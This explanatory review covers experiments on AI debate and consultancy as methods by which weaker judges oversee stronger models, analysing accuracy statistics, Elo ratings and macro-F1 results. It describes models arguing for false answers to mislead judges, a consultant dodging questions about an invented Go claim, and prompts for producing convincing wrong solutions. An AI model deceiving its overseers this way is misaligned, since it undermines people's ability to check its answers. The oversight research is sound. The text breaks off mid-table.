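On the closed tasks, debate again gave more accurate verdicts than assigned-side consultancy. The comparison with direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Hidden article: debate against answering without it | Closed tasks: debate against direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
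| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The paper charts accuracy by group and by task, and the text mainly covers which differences are statistically significant. A single task has too few questions to detect a small gain. If a judge scores 70% on 128 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. Pooling the five closed tasks gives 640 questions and cuts the margin to about 3.5 points.

To calculate the p-values, Kenton and colleagues took two protocols' results on the same questions. 10,000 times, they swapped the two results for a random subset of the questions and recalculated the difference in accuracy. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. A value of 0.037 means that a gap at least as large as GPT-3.5's would appear in about 4% of shuffles if the choice of protocol made no difference.

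This is weak evidence for debate. With four judges and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% if the tests were independent. A common correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which GPT-3.5's result would not meet. However, Gemini 1.0 Pro's p-value of 0.1 does not show that debate made no difference. Kenton and colleagues describe the benefit for these two judges as small or absent, which seems fair. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues summarised the study similarly, writing that debate without hidden information does not consistently beat direct answering.

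Kenton and colleagues set the other two judges aside because Gemini 1.5 Pro has no disadvantage against debaters that are copies of itself, and they think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate. The first exclusion follows from the experiment's design, but the second is harder to fully accept because it relies partly on the result, and a person supervising a far more capable AI might also be too weak to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post about code and logic tasks, later gave the second exclusion some support. It reports that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability, and that some judges failed to gain because they were already as strong as the critic.

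Gemini 1.5 Pro's results still help separate the effect of information from that of reasoning. When it judged copies of itself, the debaters' only advantage was access to the article. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate raised its accuracy when there was an article and lowered it when there wasn't. For this judge, the gain on extractive tasks must therefore have come from the hidden text. A debate always includes a case for the wrong answer, made here by a model as capable as the judge, and that case may sometimes talk the judge out of a correct first impression. If debate also misleads weaker judges in this way, its arguments must help them enough to outweigh that loss before their accuracy improves.

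The closed tasks also differ in the kind of advantage debaters can have over the judge. GPQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA depend heavily on factual knowledge, while PrOntoQA gives every necessary fact in the question and GSM8KQA requires little beyond arithmetic and common sense. The pooled result for GPT-3.5 could therefore reflect a knowledge gap, a reasoning gap or both.

In one TruthfulQA consultancy, the judge had to assess a factual claim it had no way to look up. The question was when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to defend an answer earlier than the official one, 2016. It claimed that a program had beaten a professional in 1996. When the judge asked for the program, the player and a source, the consultant named only a program, Handtalk, and then wrote about how hard old records are to find. The judge rejected the claim because the consultant was evasive, so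 a consultant that invented a player's name might have done better.

On MMMU, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it served as both judge and debater. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether debate helps a weaker judge. The paper is inconsistent about consultancy on this task. The main results describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but the appendix treats the multimodal task as an exception to the clear differences between debate and consultancy.

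### The GPQA pair

GPQA comes closest to a controlled test of how much hidden information contributes. Its questions are meant to be hard to answer even with a web search, and each comes with an expert's explanation of the right answer. In the closed version, nobody sees the explanation. In the extractive version, the debaters can read and quote it, while the judge is given only the question and the two answers. The two versions match in subject matter and difficulty, while QuALITY and PrOntoQA, for example, do not.

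As an invented example, suppose a judge scores 55% alone, 58% after a debate in which nobody has the explanation, 75% after a debate in which the debaters have it, and 90% when it reads the explanation itself. Debate adds 3 points without the explanation and 20 with it, so 17 of those 20 points depend on the debaters having the explanation. The judge would gain another 15 points by reading it directly.

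Kenton and colleagues created the extractive version of GPQA partly to allow this comparison. They plot both versions among the nine tasks but don't discuss the difference in the text. In their pooled results, the middle two judges gained more clearly from debate on extractive tasks than on closed ones, which is consistent with the pattern in the example. But the pooled groups also contain stories, encyclopaedia articles, arithmetic and logic, so they can't replace a direct comparison of the two GPQA versions.

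Even a large difference between the versions would leave some doubt about its cause, because an expert's explanation can contain reasoning as well as facts. For a physics problem, it may work through a calculation that a good enough solver could have done from the question alone. A debater who passes this on gives the judge finished reasoning, as does the debater who names the factors of 8,051. The explanation is hidden from the judge, but its value may lie in helping the judge reason. A story is different because the judge couldn't work out what happens in it by reasoning alone.

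The explanation also helps the debater assigned the right answer, who may otherwise not know why it is right and defend it badly. That debater can cite an authoritative text that its opponent has to argue against. The judge can also check whether a quotation really comes from the explanation, which isn't possible in the closed version. A judge could therefore do well by siding with whoever has the better verified quotation, without following the science.

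The sample size also limits the comparison. Each version has 128 questions, and the paper doesn't specify whether both versions use the same questions or the same wrong answer for each question, so a difference of a few points would mean little.

Like the QuALITY studies, the pair has no debate in which the judge can read the hidden text, so it can't show whether arguments help a judge use an explanation it already has.

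### Why the strongest judge made mistakes

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge, and the other was due to poor debating by the honest side. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

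Judges erred for a different reason when the passage was hidden. In the debates that human judges got wrong in the study by Khan and colleagues, the honest debater had usually chosen poor quotations, so the judge lacked the evidence. In the PrOntoQA debates, the judge had every statement in the puzzle and often an accurate account of the mistake, so more information would not have helped. The judge failed to follow a short chain of logic, even though the same model, as a debater, had found the error.

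The mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that supported its answer. In two, the honest debater argued weakly, and in another two, the inattentive judge let the dishonest debater focus it on only part of the question. One was a logical error by the judge, and the last involved a question that couldn't be settled without an outside source. Debate can hardly help a judge choose between two defensible answers, which was the problem in half of this small sample.

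The sample contains only mistakes, so it doesn't show how often debate corrected the judge. It also comes from a judge as capable as its debaters. A weaker judge might make more logical errors, or might more readily accept a correction it couldn't have found alone.

### Changing the debate

Kenton and colleagues varied the set-up one feature at a time, and very little made a difference. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. With a hidden passage, the opening arguments may already contain the quotations the judge needs, which would explain the result. The result is more troubling for debate on closed tasks, because a debater in a one-round debate never sees its opponent's case and so can't answer it. If one round works as well as three, the judges gained little from the rebuttals, which are supposed to be the main advantage of having an opponent.

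Using one version of each argument instead of the best of four didn't substantially reduce accuracy either. Best-of-N sampling is a stand-in for training that takes less compute, so Kenton and colleagues call this and the result for rounds mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. But it may be a poor stand-in. In training, debaters would learn what persuades the judge. In this experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the argument it rated most persuasive, and a weaker judge might have preferred another. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

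Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering made no difference or lowered accuracy. This surprised Kenton and colleagues, who suggest that writing out its own reasoning may lead a weak judge to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, the judge was relying on the debaters' arguments to some extent. Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly improve its accuracy. On three tasks the examples made the prompt so long that Gemma 7B failed to give a usable answer after a debate.

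Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in the other protocols. Putting the right answer first half the time stops this bias from favouring either side on average, but judges still make avoidable mistakes because of it. This may be one reason debate can do worse than direct answering.

### Better debaters and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, which is encouraging if debaters will keep getting better. Valentine, one of their co-authors, noted in an online comment that they had tested this only on QuALITY and hoped someone would try it on other datasets. Kenton and colleagues did so with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. If two debaters have ratings Eᵢ and Eⱼ, the chance that debater i wins is

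1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500))

Kenton and colleagues fitted ratings to 512 one-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The debaters were the four models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro entered both with and without best-of-4 sampling. Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated debater about a 61% chance.

On extractive tasks, stronger debaters had higher ratings and led to more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy varied less between debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends more on what the debaters write when it can't see the source. A judge that has the whole question can form its own view, and a better argument may not change it. However, the test used only opening arguments, so it could not measure how well a strong debater exposes an opponent's errors.

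*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a related result for debates on TruthfulQA, using a set-up modelled on the DeepMind study. The judge's performance rose with its general ability. The debaters' performance stayed flat, which the paper attributes to the adversarial format. On this closed task too, accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the judge's own ability.

In the DeepMind study, every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and the advantage was clearest on closed tasks. A simpler explanation than debate working better on those tasks is that the judge can already answer most of the questions, and so leans towards the right answer before anyone argues for it. The honest debater would then win more often even if the judge learned nothing from the debate. On closed tasks, the advantage also did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive,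 whereas Khan and colleagues had found that it did on QuALITY.

The debaters' training may also have helped the honest side. Developers had used RLHF to train these models to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this may hamper a debater assigned to argue for a false answer. They suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

### When the stronger model prefers the wrong answer

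A developer who used debate or consultancy in training would probably let a model defend the answer it prefers, and would want the judge to notice when that answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues studied this with open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, the protagonist is the debater that argues for its preferred answer.

The researchers reused existing conversations for open consultancy and open debate. They recorded the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked each question directly, with access to the article on extractive tasks. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which Gemini had argued for that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater who had argued for that answer as the protagonist. This sorts the same set of debates by whether Gemini's own answer was right, which it was on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal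 ones.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong, because the opponent's arguments made them less willing to go along with the protagonist.

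Overall accuracy can hide this difference. As an invented example, suppose a judge in open consultancy is correct 95% of the time when the stronger model is right and 15% when it is wrong, while in open debate the figures are 88% and 50%. If the stronger model is right on 84% of questions, the judge scores about 82% under either protocol. If the stronger model is right on only two thirds of questions, the judge scores about 68% in open consultancy and 75% in open debate. A judge who defers to the consultant can therefore seem accurate until the consultant becomes less reliable.

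Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on extractive tasks. On closed and multimodal tasks, the two were about equal when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, but the weaker judges did better with open consultancy on closed tasks. Debate was roughly level with direct answering for the middle two judges, so the most useful help they got on closed questions was probably a single confident recommendation from a model that was right 84% of the time.

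The verdicts on the other 16% of questions matter more for training than this suggests. If judges reward a consultant as readily for its mistakes as for its correct answers, training will reinforce the mistakes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that open debate carries less of this risk, which is the study's most favourable result for debate.

The results split by whether the stronger model chose the right answer compare only two kinds of help, open consultancy and open debate. They don't include direct answering on the same questions. A judge that answers without hearing from the stronger model can't be swayed by it, and might also get many of the questions right that the stronger model gets wrong.

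Questions that the stronger model gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. Kenton and colleagues think this explains why, when defending wrong answers, open consultants fooled judges more often than assigned consultants did. They would like to test a freer form of open debate in which both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one.

### Are the judges trained for the wrong task?

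Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate did worse than direct answering because language models may have had a lot of practice at answering questions and very little at weighing two opposing cases. Developers fine-tune models, which means training them further on chosen examples, and often pick the method that scores best on tests that ask questions directly. Users also mostly ask direct questions. The researchers suggest that some fine-tuning on debates might be enough to lift debate above direct answering. The PrOntoQA mistakes fit this explanation, since the judge ignored corrections that the same model could produce as a debater.

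The study did not test training the judge models. Six worked examples in the prompt, a mild version of such training, brought no clear improvement, but they are a poor substitute for changing the model. The study also had no human judges, who could have shown whether the difficulty is specific to language models.

Other experiments show that judges can learn to judge debates better, but in most of them the judge can't see the passage. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 569 samples from debates between people. Training it to give the right answer made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger model, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using human judges' verdicts. The judge in either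 experiment may have learned to recognise good quotations, which would not help on a closed task.

The blog post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a more direct test. It uses questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and cuts the ten options for each question to the right answer and the wrong answer that another model chose as most plausible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were trained to judge debates between copies of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The baseline for each judge was the same model trained on the same questions and answers without the debates, so any gain could not come simply from extra practice with the material. Both judges were about 6 percentage points more accurate with debate.

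As a judge, GPT-3.5 without the extra training never beat the baseline, whichever model debated. This fits the explanation Kenton and colleagues gave, although the comparison is a little unfair because the baseline judge had been trained. When the judge and debaters were the same model, GPT-4o mini seemed to gain from debate, GPT-3.5 did not, and the difference for GPT-4o was not significant. As with the DeepMind judges, debate helped more when the debaters were more capable than the judge.

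The post partly supports the idea that judges need training. It covers one test, which changed both the judge and the difficulty of the questions, so it doesn't show that training would have changed the results on the nine tasks. It also doesn't show that the trained judges learned to follow better reasoning. MMLU-Pro includes law, history and chemistry, and GPT-4o can supply more facts about all three than GPT-3.5 can. Some of the 6 points may have come from facts that the debaters supplied and the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues later turned to training the debaters, using mathematics problems that the judge could read in full.

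## School mathematics and the effect of the judge's own ability

A month after Google DeepMind's comparison appeared, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) repeated part of it using only school mathematics. The researchers took 100 word problems from GSM8K, the test DeepMind used for one of its closed tasks, and for each problem generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the wrong one.

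Four models served as judges: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The same four also debated, along with Llama 2 13B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges answered on their own (direct answering), after a consultancy, and after a single-turn debate. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed a small benefit for a particular judge.

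Panickssery and colleagues also rated the debaters with the Elo method from the DeepMind study. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the group, came last of seven with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 Turbo and fifth with itself as judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, came first with both GPT judges. The ratings clearly reflected something other than skill at mathematics, which may explain why persuasiveness did not improve accuracy. They may partly have reflected a preference for models from the judge's own family, since the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with itself.

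On QuALITY, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that stronger versions of a debater used more verified quotations, so the more persuasive debaters gave the judge more evidence from the story. A word problem has no hidden text to quote, so a debater can become more persuasive without telling the judge anything useful.

### What the judge has to check

The same three researchers later published the instructions they used to get plausible wrong solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had to brainstorm mistakes, draft at least three false solutions and pick the most convincing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues advised it against arithmetic slips and recommended misreadings, such as confusing "more" with "less". They also recommended using every number in the problem, because a solution that leaves one out looks less plausible.

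An invented problem of this kind might read: "A baker sold 40 loaves on Monday, 8 more than on Sunday. On Tuesday the baker sold twice as many as on Sunday. How many loaves did the baker sell over the three days?"

| Step | Right solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 40 − 8 = 32 | 40 + 8 = 48 |
| Tuesday | 2 × 32 = 64 | 2 × 48 = 96 |
| Three days together | 40 + 32 + 64 = 136 | 40 + 48 + 96 = 184 |

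The arithmetic in both columns is correct, so a judge who checks only that will find no error. The two solutions use different readings of the first sentence. The debater defending 136 can point out that if the baker had sold 48 loaves on Sunday, 8 more would make 56, but the baker sold 40 on Monday. The debater defending 184 can reply that "8 more" means adding 8, which sounds right to a judge who has lost track of which day had higher sales.

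A judge who can follow the test will choose 136, but that judge could probably have solved the problem without help, because the solution takes only three short steps. Debate may have added so little because a debater can save the judge little work on a school word problem, unlike on the factoring of 8,051. The single-turn format added to the difficulty, because the debater with the right answer had no second turn to respond to the misreading.

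### Judges who are copies of the debaters

Khan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty before they chose to use stories hidden from the judge. In an appendix, they describe how GPT-4 debated and judged on ten standard tests, including MMLU, with no text withheld. Debate was less accurate than GPT-4 working alone on every test except TruthfulQA.

Khan and colleagues used a demanding baseline. For each test, they took the best result from four ways of prompting GPT-4, including giving it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Picking the best of four favours the baseline a little, but debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, which should have made the judge's task easier.

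GPT-4 already scored above 70% on these tests, so Khan and colleagues wondered whether debate needed harder questions and tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively, although Khan and colleagues report this as an impression and give no figures. This problem is hard to avoid when one model plays every role, because if a question is too hard for the judge alone, the debaters may not know enough to help.

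Khan and colleagues also tried a stronger debater, with Claude 2 judging debates between copies of GPT-4. On tests such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debate than when it answered directly. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

Many papers also use the word "debate" for a method with no separate judge, in which equal models read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this use, which aims at a better joint answer, from debate as a means of oversight. The fair comparison for it is a vote among the same number of independent answers, since several attempts usually beat one even if the models never communicate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 small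 open models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so they compared each debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. On GSM8K, the models averaged 87.9% alone, 91.2% with debate and 91.0% with the vote, and across the tests debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also reports limited gains, along with more cases in which every model agreed on a wrong answer. *Remember and Reweight* (2026), however, adds a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence, and its version of debate beats nine-answer voting on average. These results don't settle whether debate helps a supervisor, since a vote among copies of a model doesn't much help someone who doubts the model's honesty.

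### The judge's ability and the debaters' ability

The gap in ability between judge and debaters can grow because the judge gets worse or because the debaters get better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* separates these two effects. In it, Engels, Baek and colleagues had each of 13 models judge debates by each of the 13, using 20 questions each from TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, QuALITY and BoolQ. As in the DeepMind study, only the debaters could read the articles for QuALITY and BoolQ.

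They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, a gap that implies voters would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest model's about 83% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because voters may reward a pleasing style.

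Each model then received one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The Elo formula from the DeepMind study, with 400 in place of 500, converts the gap between the judge's and debaters' ratings into the probability that the judge picks the right answer.

The researchers expected the rating for a task to depend on general ability, g, in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model cannot do the task, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

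E(g) = E(g₁) + α × (g − g₁)

Above g₂, the model does the task as well as it can be done, and the rating levels off again. The slope α measures how much general ability contributes to the task. When the data did not show all three stages, the researchers fitted a simpler line.

On QuALITY and PrOntoQA, as on TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed roughly level. On BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. The debaters' rating would be expected to stay level if a stronger model argues both sides better, because the improvements cancel. A judge therefore seems to have done about as well with strong debaters as with weak ones.

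Every pairing on a dataset was tested on the same 20 questions, so an unusual set of questions could distort the trend. The trend also describes accuracy after a debate, not how much the debate improved it. A more capable judge would normally do better without a debate too, at least on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, and the experiment has no baseline in which judges answer directly. Accuracy could therefore rise with the judge's ability whether debate helps every judge, helps none, or helps weak judges and hinders strong ones.

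The researchers also used the fitted lines to estimate how well debate would work with a 400-point gap between the supervisor and the model it supervises, allowing for intermediate models that supervise one another in a chain. The estimate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is discouraging, but the weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so the estimate depends on the trends remaining linear beyond the data.

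### A calculator for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran their calculator experiment on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku debated with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 debated without one.

They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare methods of supervision. If the judge's verdicts are to train a model, what matters is how much more the model earns by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

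agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that instead. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their logs is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

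If a judge believes whatever the model says, p(true) and p(false) are both 1, so their difference is zero and the model has no incentive to be honest.

The change matters less for debate. When identical debaters argue simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model takes, because its opponent takes the other. So p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the measure depends only on how confident the judge is in the right answer. The same is true when the judge answers directly. The new measure therefore mainly changes how consultancy is scored, and when the judge has all the material, it has little effect on the main comparison, between debate and direct answering.

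| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The scores in the table use squared errors instead of logarithms, to avoid infinite scores, and can range from −2 to 2. For a judge alone or a simultaneous debate, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge gives the right answer. The judge alone scored 1.24, which corresponds to about 81%, and the two simultaneous debates scored 1.38 and 1.42, which correspond to about 85% and 86%. The judge's average confidence in the right answer was therefore 4 or 5 percentage points higher with debate, though the share of correct verdicts need not have risen by the same amount. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

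Consultancy scored far below a single argument that the judge could not question. The researchers conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may have contributed, because consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

The calculator probably explains little of debate's gain, although the averages combine debaters with and without it and so do not isolate its effect. The false solutions relied on misreadings, because the researchers expected debaters with calculators to avoid arithmetic slips. In the baker's problem, a calculator would confirm every line of both solutions.

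The paper also reports that the truth had a larger advantage when debaters were more able, which seems to contradict the same researchers' 2024 result. But the 2024 result rated ability from matches between different models, whereas the later paper uses a debater's expected score, which is the average of its scores for defending the true and false answers, weighted by how often it would choose each. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the expected score and the agent score difference are both calculated from the probability the judge gives the right answer. Once the judge leans towards that answer, any increase in the probability raises both. The later trend therefore follows partly from how the two measures are calculated, and it was estimated from only five debater set-ups.

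### Does debate need a judge of middling ability?

These results suggest that debate may help only judges in a middle range, able enough to follow the arguments but not so able that they need no help. A little arithmetic shows why such a range could exist. Suppose a judge answers a share a of the questions correctly alone. Debate then corrects a share r of the judge's wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

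gain = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Debate helps only if the judge's accuracy without it, a, is below r ÷ (r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and s is the share of right answers it spoils. If r is 30% and s is 10%, the break-even point is 75%. At those rates, a judge who scores 60% alone would gain 6 percentage points, while one who scores 90% would lose 6 because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

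A weak judge makes many errors that debate could correct, but it may be unable to tell which debater is right. If a judge scores 55% alone, and debate corrects 15% of its wrong answers but makes 20% of the right ones wrong, its score falls by about 4 percentage points. Debate can therefore lower accuracy for both weak and strong judges, though for different reasons.

The evidence for the upper limit is stronger. GPT-4 gained nothing on tests where it already did well, and in the study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after closed-task debates between copies of itself. But in both cases the judge was as able as the debaters, so the results don't show whether a judge who scores 90% could still gain from debaters who score 99%. Such debaters might correct most of the judge's remaining errors and turn very few of its right answers into wrong ones, which would move the break-even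 point above 90%.

The evidence for the lower limit is weaker. Claude 2 and Gemma 7B did not benefit from stronger debaters, but that result is also part of the reason for calling them too weak. Carro and colleagues kept the debater fixed and varied the judge, and found that people corrected their judgments while weaker models did not. But people and language models differ in more than ability, so this result does not establish where the limit is either.

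The GSM8K replication is hard to square with the idea that debate helps judges of middling ability. Its judges ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, wide enough to include some of middling ability, yet debate produced no consistent gain. Perhaps debate helps only a narrow range of judges when checking an argument takes nearly as much skill as finding the answer. GPT-4o mini's gain on the same kind of problem suggests that some judges do fall within that range.

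If there is a middle range of judge ability, it must depend on the questions and the debaters as well as the judge, because the same judge may be strong on word problems and weak on physics. The range would also explain little if experimenters could find it only by seeing where debate had worked. Elasky and colleagues propose a condition that can be measured beforehand, which is that the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

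## Checking code, grid puzzles and olympiad mathematics with a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested that condition on two kinds of problem that a computer can mark. For code, they used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. For logic, they used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

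A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then give two speeches. A weaker judge from the same family of models reads the problem, the solution and the exchange, and marks the solution right or wrong. None of the three can see the tests or the correct grid, so the judge has the same information as the debaters. The proposer argues for its own solution and the critic may agree with it, so neither has to defend an assigned answer.

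The judge also marks solutions in three other formats. The first is the answer-only baseline. The second is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The third is a short form of debate, in which the judge sees the critic's opening position but none of the speeches.

### Scoring a judge who marks solutions

The proposers were right 60% to 74% of the time, so a judge could reach that accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

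The table shows how this works for one pairing on code, Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B, with the published error rates scaled to 1,000 solutions. Both models are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 35B and 122B are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| | Consultancy: approved | Consultancy: rejected | Debate: approved | Debate: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions (737) | 702 | 35 | 703 | 34 |
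| Wrong solutions (263) | 160 | 103 | 87 | 176 |

For each kind of solution, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × solutions of that kind marked correctly ÷ (2 × solutions of that kind marked correctly + all the judge's mistakes)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. With consultancy, the judge makes 35 + 160 = 195 mistakes. Its F1 is 1,404 ÷ 1,599 = 0.88 for right solutions and 206 ÷ 401 = 0.51 for wrong ones, for an average of 0.70. With debate, it makes 121 mistakes, and its F1 scores are 0.92 and 0.74, for an average of 0.83. Macro-F1 rises by about 14 points (a point is 0.01), while accuracy rises by about 7, from 80.5% to 87.9%. Macro-F1 rises more because wrong solutions are about a quarter of the total but account for half the score.

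### Gains over consultancy

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Debate minus consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% and 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% and 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
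| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five judges. For the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points but not a large one.

Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from code, where the gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 when they simplified the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to trace the program through an example, and to reject the program only after finding a specific input on which it fails. They also tried a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which is the same model as the debaters.

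| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate's score hardly changes from row to row, but the scores without a critic rise by as much as 14 points. Debate's gain over consultancy shrinks to 1.9 points in the last row and is no longer statistically significant. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from instructions that made a small judge worse at working without a critic. Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, however, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form the software could not read.

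Giving the judge more text to read does not explain the gain on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the Qwen3-4B judge got worse by almost 6.

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, the mistake Elasky and colleagues care most about. The next table shows false approvals and false rejections as percentages of all verdicts for the three pairings that gained from debate.

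| Judge | Answer only: false approvals, false rejections | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0, 4.7 | 16.0, 3.5 | 8.7, 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, grids | 13.3, 10.8 | 18.3, 0.8 | 8.3, 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5, grids | 16.0, 21.0 | 27.7, 2.5 | 18.5, 0.8 |

False approvals were 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy. But on grid puzzles, consultancy had raised them above the answer-only baseline, because a judge who hears the proposer explain its rule is more likely to approve both right and wrong grids. Opus 4.5 approved slightly more wrong grids after a debate than when it saw only the solution. It improved on the baseline by approving right grids that it had rejected without the debate.

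### The two proposed conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at marking solutions than the judge is in the answer-only baseline, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one. This was true of all five debaters here, including the two that brought no gain, so it is not enough to make a critic helpful.

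To measure checking, Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the judges' verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table gives the rates for correct verdicts. Its macro-F1 scores for the critics are calculated from the published rates at which the critics agreed with right and wrong solutions.

| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
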